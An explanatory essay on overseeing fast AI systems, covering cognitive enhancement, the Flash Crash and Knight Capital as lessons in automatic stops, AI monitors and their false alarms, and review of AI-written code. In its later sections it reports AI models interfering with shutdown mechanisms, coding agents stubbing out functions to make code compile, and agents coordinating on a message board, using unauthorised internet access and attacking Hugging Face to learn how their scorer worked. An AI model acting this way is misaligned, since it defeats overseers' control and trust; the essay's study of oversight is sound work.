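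The trial had 40 participants aged 18 to 35. Each came for four sessions at least a week apart and received one of the three drugs or a placebo each time, in random order. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was given in each session. In every session the participants attempted eight puzzles twice. They had four minutes per attempt and almost never reached the limit.

| Drug and dose | Extra time per attempt | Extra moves per attempt |
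|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate, 30 mg | 29.1 seconds | 6.1 |
| Dextroamphetamine, 15 mg | 18.8 seconds | 7.2 |
| Modafinil, 200 mg | 9.1 seconds (could be chance) | 1.9 (could be chance) |

A move here means putting an item into the knapsack or taking one out. On methylphenidate, participants spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. They found the best combination in about half of their attempts, and the drugs did not significantly change that. Their knapsacks were slightly less valuable on the drugs, apparently by about 0.3% of the maximum.

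The value gained per move clearly fell, by as much as if the puzzles had become 1.5 points harder on a difficulty scale from 0 to 4. Bowman and colleagues traced this to less systematic play, since the first full knapsack that participants tried had less in common with the best one when they had taken a drug. The drugs made people work longer but did not significantly change the number of seconds they spent on each move.

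Bowman and colleagues also report that people who gained more than average per move on the placebo tended to gain less than average on the drugs, and vice versa. That finding needs to be replicated, because each person made only 16 attempts per session. The trial also used single doses at the high end of the clinical range in healthy young adults, so its results are weak evidence about people who take these drugs for a diagnosed condition.

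In an earlier trial, in 2017, Andreas Franke and colleagues gave 39 tournament chess players modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo before 15-minute games against a computer. On all three drugs the players also thought longer, but they lost more games by running out of time, and their overall results did not improve. When the researchers excluded games lost on time, players scored better on modafinil and methylphenidate. This suggests that stimulants may sometimes improve decisions when time is plentiful, but an overseer with ten minutes needs to decide well under time pressure. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, a review of the wider evidence, also found no general effect of smart drugs, because the effects vary by drug and dose.

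### Faster output from brain implants

A brain-computer interface records signals from the brain and turns them into commands or words. The fastest ones use electrodes implanted in areas that control speech. When a paralysed person tries to speak, software identifies the intended sounds and assembles them into sentences.

Casey Harrell, a 47-year-old climate campaigner with the nerve disease ALS, has used such an implant for everyday conversation, e-mail and work. *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026), a news report, says that he communicated more than 1.9 million words in nearly two years, at an average of about 56 words a minute. That is about 565 hours of talking, or three-quarters of an hour a day. Another system mentioned in the report averaged 78 words a minute. The table converts these speeds to bits using Zheng and Meister's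 assumption of five bits a word.

| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Average typist | 51 | 4.3 |
| Harrell's implant, in daily life | 56 | 4.7 |
| Pat Bennett's implant, in tests | 62 | 5.2 |
| Fastest implant in the news report | 78 | 6.5 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Clear spoken presentation | 160 | 13 |

These conversions ignore errors, which can be frequent. Bennett, who also has ALS, took part in a Stanford study published in 2023. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, her system got 23.8% of the words wrong, according to UA.News' *Brain implant helped woman communicate 62 words per minute*. With a 50-word vocabulary, the error rate was 9.1%. Devices that stay outside the skull are much slower. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people using a headband to point at targets reached 0.3 to 0.5 bits a second,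 compared with roughly 5 to 6 using an ordinary mouse.

An implant slightly faster than an average typist greatly helps someone who cannot speak, but it offers much less to a healthy person who can already talk at twice that speed. Elon Musk, co-founder of the implant company Neuralink, has said that people need a high-bandwidth link to computers because communicating through fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still communicate at about 10 bits a second with such a link, and that he could use a telephone instead.

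Even if their prediction were off by several times, the conclusion would still hold for most intellectual work. Suppose an author writes 1,000 words in an eight-hour day. At 51 words a minute, the typing takes 20 minutes. An implant that output text instantly would save about 4% of the day, and the author would still have to decide what to write.

Implants with more electrodes will also detect more activity that the user never meant to express. Entrepreneur's *She Couldn’t Speak Until a Revolutionary Brain Implant* describes a 68-year-old woman who received a device with more than 400 electrodes from Paradromics in June 2026. She used it to talk to her grandchildren by phone, and it also worked when she only imagined speaking. Matt Angle, the company's chief executive, said it could pick up words even when she was only listening to them. Jiang argues that users must therefore select and confirm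 what counts as their own message, and that this step will increasingly limit how fast they can communicate. A word that becomes active in the brain may be only one of several that a speaker is considering.

### Would a computer link improve problem-solving?

Besides speeding up output, an implant might connect the brain to a computer that did part of the thinking. Benson-Tilsen, the advocate of germline engineering, doubts that this would greatly improve creative work on philosophical problems. His main reason, in the overview he published as tsvibt, is that programmers don't know what the computer should do with the signals it receives. They can write a program that multiplies numbers, but nobody knows how to write one that takes in a half-formed idea as a pattern of neural activity and returns something useful.

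Cochlear implants show that a brain can learn to use artificial signals. Many deaf people come to understand speech through about 20 electrodes in the inner ear. But the designers of these implants knew what information to send, because they knew which sounds the wearer was missing. The designers of an implant meant to help someone solve an open problem would not know what to send, because nobody has a comparable description of the thought that would solve it. And if a computer's answer can be put into words, a person can read it on a screen without surgery.

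Benson-Tilsen is more hopeful about linking brain tissue to other brain tissue, since neurons may learn to use the new connections on their own. Electrodes could join distant parts of one brain through wires, which he guesses would be faster and more compact than nerve fibres for about the same energy. He thinks a major effect would require more than a million connections, whereas present implants provide fewer than 10,000. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, and they don't carry the return signals that pass between neurons at a natural synapse and may matter for learning.

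Benson-Tilsen thinks linking two people's brains is worth trying because it might need only thousands of connections. The pair could exchange information faster than by talking, and perhaps share impressions that neither could put into words. He doesn't expect this to make them much better at philosophy. They would be a very close team of two, but would still have the same shared blind spots.

### Thirty years of enhanced children

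Biology is also slow to supply numbers. Suppose that a programme produces 10,000 enhanced children a year, spread evenly over each year, and that they start work at 22. After t years, where t is between 22 and 52, the number old enough to work is

N = 10,000 × (t − 22)

| Years since the first births | Children born so far | Aged 22 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 22 | 220,000 | 0 |
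| 25 | 250,000 | 30,000 |
| 30 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

If the first children were born in 2032, the programme would have 80,000 adults in 2062, ignoring deaths. Another 220,000 people would still be growing up. About 170,000 of them would be between 5 and 21, and they would need more than 11,000 teachers at one for every 15 pupils. Each new cohort would have to learn everything from the beginning.

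In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 AI agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. The programme would match that number after 25 years. But agents don't sleep, and 30,000 working around the clock would put in as many hours as 126,000 people on a 40-hour week. Anthropic can also start another agent as soon as it has a free computer, and the agent begins with everything its model has already learned. Even if the number of agents grew by only 10% a year, it would exceed 500,000 by the time the programme had its 80,000 adults.

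The enhanced people might have the advantage in what each worker can do, which a headcount doesn't measure. They would differ from one another, while agents that run on the same model tend to share its mistakes. How much they added would depend on how able they were. If IQ follows a bell curve, about 3.5 million people alive today score above 150. If the programme's adults averaged 150, half of them would score above it, adding 40,000 people, or about 1%, to that group. If they averaged 205, the level that Benson-Tilsen wants, they would be 80,000 people of a kind that has probably never existed. The world already has far more people above 150 than a programme of this size could produce, so the programme makes sense as a source of better judgement.

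### Small gains for many people

Small improvements that could reach hundreds of millions of people may be a better comparison than a programme for 10,000 children a year. Because very high ability is so rare, a slight rise in the average greatly increases the number of people who have it. The table shows the effect of a 3-point IQ gain, a fifth of a standard deviation, for everyone in a population of a billion.

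| IQ above | People now | People after a 3-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 22.8 million | 35.9 million |
| 145 | 1.35 million | 2.56 million |
| 160 | 32,000 | 72,000 |
| 190 | 1 | 3 |
| 205 | 0 | 0 |

The gain would add 1.2 million people with IQs above 145, fifteen times the number of adults in the 30-year programme. It would also make everyone else a little better at their work. Changes of this size have happened before. In 2022, Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that lead from petrol had lowered Americans' IQs by an average of 2.6 points. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found in 2018 that an extra year of schooling raises IQ scores by roughly 1 to 5 points.

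The table relies on the assumption, though, that the ablest people gain as much as everyone else. Cleaning up lead mainly helps people the lead would have harmed, and a country can do it only once. More schooling may improve tested skills more than general ability. Benson-Tilsen agrees that eliminating lead poisoning should be a priority but doesn't think it would greatly raise the highest level of intelligence people reach. He dismisses today's drugs and brain-computer interfaces as "weaksauce". Even if the full gain were real, almost nobody would reach the level he thinks the hardest problems require.

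Better organisation could help much sooner, because it works on adults who already have jobs. Making the world's nearly 9 million researchers 1% more productive would be equivalent to adding about 90,000 researchers, more than the enhancement programme would supply in 30 years. The printing press and the search engine surely raised productivity by far more than 1%. So the case for a collective advantage is strong where people can divide up the work and recognise a good result. They can do neither when nobody understands the problem well enough to break it into parts.

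Benson-Tilsen includes shared tools and ways of organising people among his methods but expects less from them. Nobody can see exactly how a good thinker thinks, so other people find it hard to copy or correct that thinking, and what works in one research group may fail in another. Organisation also gives people no lasting lead over machines, because a better way to divide work or record results would help AI agents too, and a company could give it to all of them on the same day.

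## Stopping fast systems: the 2010 Flash Crash

People can't be enhanced to think thousands of times faster, so anyone who has to interrupt a very fast machine needs some other way to act quickly enough. Financial exchanges faced this problem before AI developers did, because trading programs place and cancel orders within thousandths of a second. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and largely recovered in about half an hour. Near the bottom of the fall, an automatic rule halted the most important market for five seconds. Experts still disagree about the cause.

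### Thirty-six minutes in May

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Prices were already volatile and buyers were becoming scarce when, at 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The report did not name the company, but officials confirmed that it was Waddell & Reed, according to the Los Angeles Times (2010).

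The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 4,500 in the next. This is reasonable when heavy trading means there are many buyers, but trading can also be heavy because the same contracts keep changing hands.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold very little at any time, bought many of the contracts and then resold them, often to one another. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. These trades counted as volume, so the mutual fund's program could sell faster. It finished the sale in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of that size, which the company made partly by hand and partly with programs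 that considered price and time, took more than five hours.

The E-mini fell more than 5% in the four and a half minutes before 2:45:27. By then, offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. Terrence Duffy (2010), executive chairman of CME Group, which runs the E-mini's exchange, told senators that the price then dropped 12.75 points, about 1.2%, in roughly half a second. It fell the last six points in five thousandths of a second, according to CME Group.

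At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds. After trading resumed, the price rose more than 40 points in three minutes. By 3:08 the E-mini had almost returned to its level before the fall.

### How the five-second rule worked

Many investors give an exchange stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a chosen level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next, and so on. CME Group's Stop Logic rule is meant to prevent such a cascade. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) explains that the rule pauses trading when stop orders would move the price beyond a set range, which was six points for the E-mini. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. The exchange then finds a reopening price by auction, as it does each morning.

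The rule works without information about who is selling or why. It also paused yen futures for five seconds after someone entered a large order by mistake, according to FX Markets' *Fat-finger error halts yen trading on CME*.

The pause on 6 May didn't stop the mutual fund's program, which sold more than half of its contracts afterwards, as prices rose. The pause probably helped by giving buyers time to return. A single event can't prove this, because prices had fallen so far that buyers might have returned anyway.

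The pause applied only to CME Group's exchange, and many individual shares went on falling. The New York Stock Exchange had its own rule that slowed trading in Accenture, a consulting firm. But orders then went to other exchanges, where Accenture shares, which had been worth about $40, sold for one cent. As CME Group pointed out, E-mini prices were already recovering by then. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar brief pauses in every market.

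### Milliseconds, minutes and months

| Event | Time it took |
|---|---|
| Last 6 points of the E-mini's fall | 5 milliseconds |
| A person pressing a button when an expected light comes on | about 250 milliseconds |
| Last 12.75 points of the fall | about 500 milliseconds |
| Automatic pause | 5 seconds |
| Fall of more than 5% | 4½ minutes |
| Preliminary official report | 12 days |
| Joint report on the causes | 147 days |

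A person watching the price could perhaps have pressed a button within the last half-second, but only if they had already decided to. Noticing that this fall was unlike the earlier ones and deciding to close a major market because of it would have taken many seconds, and probably minutes. An emulation running at 10,000 times human speed would have had the equivalent of 83 minutes in that half-second, plenty of time to decide. The exchange stopped trading with an automatic rule that required no intelligence.

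No such rule could have explained the crash. *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (2010) presented the joint report almost five months after the crash. The investigators would have had to work about 2.5 million times faster to finish during the five-second pause. Even then, they would have had to wait for trading firms to send their records.

### The argument over the cause

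The joint report traced the crash to a mutual fund's large automated sale in a market that was already short of buyers. Nanex, a market data company, objected that the fund had never submitted orders to sell immediately at whatever price buyers offered. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen later examined the sale and found that about half of the fund's orders were of this kind.

Menkveld and Yueshen have a different explanation for the depth of the fall. Normally, if the E-mini becomes cheap compared with the shares in the index, traders buy it and sell the shares, which brings in buyers from other markets. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), they present what they call suggestive evidence that this link broke down, so the seller had to rely on buyers in one market. INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* compares the early signs to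 the mild first waves of an earthquake and recommends watching the link more closely.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders followed the same trading pattern on the day of the crash as on the three previous days. Their 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they couldn't have absorbed a sale of 75,000. They did sell about 2,000 contracts aggressively just before the pause, while the price was falling sharply. The joint report drew on an early version of this research, so the two are not independent. If the finding is right, an investigator examining any one of these programs would have found it behaving normally while the market collapsed.

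There was also a dispute about whether anyone could have seen the crash coming. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'*, argued that their measure of one-sided trading, VPIN, had given a warning. VPIN divides trading into n successive batches of V contracts each and compares purchases started by buyers (B) with sales started by sellers (S):

VPIN = Σ |B − S| / (nV), summed over the n batches

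VPIN is zero if buyers and sellers each start half of the trades in every batch, and 0.4 if one side starts 70% of them. A high value may mean that some traders know something the others don't, which makes it risky to trade with them. According to Liberty Street Economics (2012), a New York Fed blog, the measure's inventors calculated that it reached its highest level ever at 2:30 p.m., just before the crash.

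Andersen and Bondarenko, in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, found instead that VPIN reached its record after the crash and was a poor predictor of sudden price movements. VPIN's inventors replied in *VPIN and the Flash Crash: A Comment* (2012) that the critics had tested a method the inventors did not advocate. The two sides disagreed about when VPIN had peaked, even though they were analysing the same afternoon with the same kind of data.

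In April 2015, the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with market manipulation. Prosecutors said he had placed large sell orders that he planned to cancel, which made the market look weaker than it was. His part in the crash is disputed too.

A simple rule set in advance could act fast enough to interrupt the fall, and nobody had to settle any of this first. People needed judgement to choose the rule and to explain the crash, but they could take their time over both. They could also choose the next rule before they had the full explanation. SEC chairman Mary Schapiro told senators on 20 May that exchanges were already working on pauses for individual shares while the investigation continued.

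### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The trading firm Knight Capital had no automatic stop on its order router, the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an SEC order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, describes what happened on 1 August 2012.

When Knight installed new software on the router's eight servers, a technician missed one. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new type of order activated it. A programming change in 2005 had disconnected this function from the counter that tracked when an order was complete, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $170,000 a second.

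From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that named the old function, but they weren't designed as alerts and staff didn't act on them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. The screen they were using relied on people to spot problems and didn't show the account's limit, so they had to know it already.

They tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated the old function on those servers too, which made the problem worse.

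Knight had not connected the account's $2 million limit to anything that could block orders. Its unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, and if they had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed the limit in less than a second. The SEC also found that Knight had no check comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it, and no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system. Either of these might have prevented most of the loss. Knight did have automatic shutdowns for some strategies in another part of the firm.

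A rule adopted in November 2010 already required brokers to have such controls. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

### Pauses with side effects

US exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts, called circuit breakers, after the crash of October 1987. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index was down about 9% at its lowest point, which did not trigger a halt because the lowest threshold was 10%. Since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 has halted all US share trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall halts it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day.

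Individual shares also have price bands, based on their average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% in either direction for most of the day. If trading stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, every US exchange pauses trading in the share for at least five minutes, so orders can no longer move to another exchange as they did with Accenture.

These bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds that day. Most involved exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. The many pauses made this difficult and risky, and some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

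China had a worse experience with trading halts. In January 2016 its exchanges began halting trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closing for the day after a 7% fall. The rule was badly designed because the two thresholds were so close together that investors had a reason to sell quickly after the first halt, before the second one could stop them. On 7 January the market reached both thresholds after about 15 minutes of actual trading. The computers applied the rule correctly, but regulators suspended it that night.

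A pause also can't end a fall that has a lasting cause. The 7% rule halted US trading on four days in March 2020 as the coronavirus spread. On three of those days, the market closed lower than it had been when trading halted.

### Automatic stops for AI agents

An AI agent often takes several seconds to choose an action, so an automatic stop can easily be fast enough. Deciding what should trigger it is harder. A six-point price drop is easy to measure, and it means the same thing whoever caused it. An agent copying a customer database might be making a backup or stealing the data, and the commands could be identical.

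Researchers and companies worked on several kinds of automatic stop in 2025 and 2026. The simplest kinds cap an agent's spending, running time or number of actions, or make it wait for human approval before it accesses certain systems. These would protect well against a fault like Knight's, but much less well against an agent that does serious harm in one permitted action or divides a harmful task into small steps. In some experiments, AI models have also interfered with the mechanism meant to shut them down.

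Other systems use a second AI model to monitor an agent's actions and stop it if something looks wrong. The monitor has to make judgements at machine speed, and even a good one will raise many false alarms if harm is rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor that catches nine of the ten, but also flags one harmless action in a thousand, will stop the agents about 1,009 times a day. Fewer than 1% of those stops will be justified. Staff who get a thousand alarms a day may come to treat them as Knight's staff treated the e-mails.

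Stopping a market is also safer than stopping an AI agent. Nobody can trade for five seconds, and the exchange can cancel the worst trades afterwards. An agent halted halfway through moving a company's files may leave them unusable, and nobody can take back data it has already sent out. Copies of the agent running at other companies will carry on unless those companies have agreed to stop theirs too.

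An overseer faces three questions, about time, coverage and judgement, and a stopping rule deals mainly with time. The five-second pause in the Flash Crash gave traders enough time to decide whether to buy at a given price. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI needed about a week to trace it to its own agents. A company that paused its agents long enough for that kind of inquiry would go days without their work, which gives it a reason to restart them before anyone has finished reading what they did.

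## Reviewing large volumes: AI-written code and a 1,200-agent incident

Someone has to find out what an AI system did, even if nobody had to stop it. Often each piece of its work is easy to understand, but there is too much to read. Few employers can hire enough reviewers, so many now use AI systems to read what other AI systems have written.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it makes the change part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

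The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply cut their work into smaller pieces.

| Measure | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times as many) |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
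| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. For every 100 pull requests before the mandate, there were about 310 in April 2026. People reviewed 89 of the original 100 and about 211 of the 310, so the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Much of the extra human reviewing consisted of approvals without a comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved twice as many.

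There was no obvious sharp drop in code quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers did not do a disproportionate amount of bug fixing in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. This is some evidence against a surge of faults that quickly break something, but it is weak evidence about faults that take months to appear and no evidence about undiscovered security holes. The merge rate is even less informative about quality, because more lenient review also raises it.

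The company also didn't assign AI tools at random. Developers chose when to start and how much to use them, and the most productive ones started early. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level, though the size of the effect depends on the method. The figures on review only describe one company over time, so they can't show how many more faults people would have caught if they had kept reviewing 89% of the code. The company placed no limit on spending on AI tools, so its gains are probably larger than most companies would see.

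### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and memory leaks. In May 2026 he had AI agents translate it into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of these mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, and that he was the only engineer supervising them.

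Sumner used about 50 workflows, most of them loops in which one agent wrote code, two looked for faults and another applied the corrections. At peak, 64 agents worked at once and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year for the same work. That is plausible, since The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI* describes how a rewrite that a team expects to finish in nine months can take more than two years.

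Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the story. But the new version is in use. The programmer Simon Willison found what he calls "convincing" evidence of it in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool (Willison, 2026).

If a careful reviewer can read 400 lines of code an hour, reading the old program's 535,496 lines would take about 1,340 hours, or 15 people working eight hours a day for all 11 days. The final change added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 2,520 hours, or 29 people. One person working the same schedule could have read about 3.5% of the added lines. The rate of 400 is only an assumption, and at 200 lines an hour the hours and reviewers needed would double.

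Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the Zig original and also checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies. When something went wrong, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code himself. For example, when he asked the agents to get the code to compile, they began replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to justify the workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. A single instruction can correct thousands of lines this way, but only if somebody notices the problem.

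### What the tests replaced

Instead of reading every line, Sumner relied mainly on Bun's test suite. A test runs part of a program and compares the result with the expected one. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, not Zig, so they worked on both the old and new versions. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner merged the new code after every test had passed on all the systems Bun supports and he had checked that the agents weren't skipping any.

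The tests served as a checker because running them takes far less effort than reading the code. Their results also didn't depend on how the agents understood the code. An agent that misunderstood a piece of Zig might write the wrong Rust, and a reviewer running on the same model might make the same mistake, but a test could still fail.

By July, users and developers had still found 19 regressions, things that worked in the old version but not in the new one. All 19 now have fixes. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. The line ran a step that the program needed and checked the result. Zig ran the step and the check in every version of the program, but Rust removed both from the version that users receive and kept them in the version that developers use to find bugs, so that version worked correctly.

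Nineteen is a small number for a million lines, but tests can catch a fault only if it affects something somebody thought to test. Tests would offer little protection against code an agent had deliberately written to misbehave on one rare input. After the merge, Sumner's team did 11 rounds of AI security review. They also ran a program that, by July, had fed 100 billion generated inputs to Bun's parsers, the parts that interpret files. This led to about 15 more pull requests.

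A translation is also unusually easy to test, because the old program defines the right behaviour. At the company He and colleagues studied, the AI system often wrote new features instead, and somebody must first decide what a new feature should do. If the same AI system also writes the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

### Seventy thousand messages

Records of what AI agents have done rarely come with tests. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It intended the agents to work separately, but many began exchanging messages, and hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

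The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
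| 8 July | Agents set up their main message board |
| 11 July | About 700 agents take part in the attack on Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken into its systems |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its involvement public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their findings |

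OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the main attack to trace it to its own agents, and 46 days to publish a full account.

By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. At one minute each, reading them would take about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks for one person. A minute may be too short, since some entries were whole files and many messages were strings of abbreviations that made little sense without the earlier discussion. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. If all three had read for eight hours a day, they would have covered about 12% of the board. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each a long record of one agent's actions and reasoning.

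The investigators gave most of this reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was still too much for three people to check thoroughly. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes, but says that nobody could have carried out a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

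### What many readers can divide

Thirty people could read the whole message board in about a week. If one message openly proposed an attack, whoever read it could report it without knowing what the other 29 were reading. The same is true of a line of code that contains an obvious error.

But suppose a plan consists of five messages that each look harmless. If an organiser deals the messages out at random among 30 readers, the chance that one reader gets all five is (1/30)⁴, or one in 810,000. Readers could pass anything suspicious to a coordinator, but they would have no reason to pass on these messages. They could also write summaries for the coordinator to combine, though each reader would have to decide what to leave out before anyone knew which details mattered. METR's AI analysts had this problem, and they often failed to highlight the most important findings in their reports.

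The agents in the July incident passed work to one another instead of each following its own plan, so giving each reader all the messages from certain agents would help less. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to others, which often passed parts of those tasks on again. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had received work that originated with this agent. Finding this required following the assignments from agent to agent.

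Readers can find some large patterns by dividing the work, as long as they know what to count. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had solved. A group of readers could establish this by noting the task in each message and adding up the results, but someone would first have to suspect that unsolved tasks were important. Questions about motive are harder to divide. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer judged their work, and less to steal answers. To reach a conclusion like that, an investigator has to find one explanation that fits many messages and consider whether another would fit better.

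Some questions about an incident can't be answered from the records, however many people read them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to interview staff and rerun the models in similar situations. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

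OpenAI's staff had some of the relevant information weeks before the attack. In late May, one team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage on an internal system, and security staff investigated and rebuilt the system. The people leading that response did not know about the message board or realise what the agents' communication meant, and OpenAI resumed the tests. More staff would not have helped unless someone had connected the two discoveries.

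In a smaller example from the Bun project, an agent used a temporary value of 64 to set a limit on stored filenames and added a comment that a later stage of the work would supply the right value, but that never happened. As a result, the program could hold only about 270,000 filenames instead of 8.4 million, too few for some real projects. A reviewer who saw only that line could reasonably have approved it. To catch the fault, someone had to remember the comment and check whether the agents had later replaced the value.

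### AI reviewers as extra readers

AI reviewers can supply a lot of coverage cheaply, but a second or third adds little if it shares the first one's blind spots.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Two reviews by new Opus sessions caught 42.7% of the 150 errors, while one review by Opus and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so its advantage may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from variety.

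Song's small, single-author study raises doubts about one feature of the Bun project, although Song could not verify the origin of some of the data and left out one set of reviews. Sumner's reviewers ran on Claude models, like the agents that wrote the code, but they saw only the code and not the author's reasoning. He argues that this makes them more critical, because an author is biased towards getting its work accepted. In Song's experiment, reviewing in a new session made little difference. It scored 28.6% on a measure combining the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct, compared with 27.1% for reviewing in the original session, and the gap could be chance. Sumner also told his reviewers to assume that the code was wrong, which may have mattered more. They did catch serious memory errors in code that had already compiled.

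Choosing a different company's model does not guarantee different mistakes. Song cites a 2025 analysis of more than 350 language models by Elliot Kim and colleagues. In one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four possible answers, two models picking wrong ones at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models also made more similar errors, so this problem may not disappear as models improve.

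A reviewer can also make good work worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models write solutions to 116 programming problems and then review each other's work and their own. The reviewer could not run the code and had to submit either the original or a corrected version. The table gives the share of final solutions that passed hidden tests.

| Model that wrote the solution | No review | Review by Claude Opus 4.7 | Review by GPT-5.5 |
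|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Opus gained nothing from reviewing its own solutions, because it repaired three and broke three others. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus's solutions, it repaired three and broke 13. Opus was a valuable reviewer of GPT-5.5's solutions, but the results were still no better than when Opus wrote the solutions itself. In this experiment, the reviewer's capability mattered much more than a different point of view.

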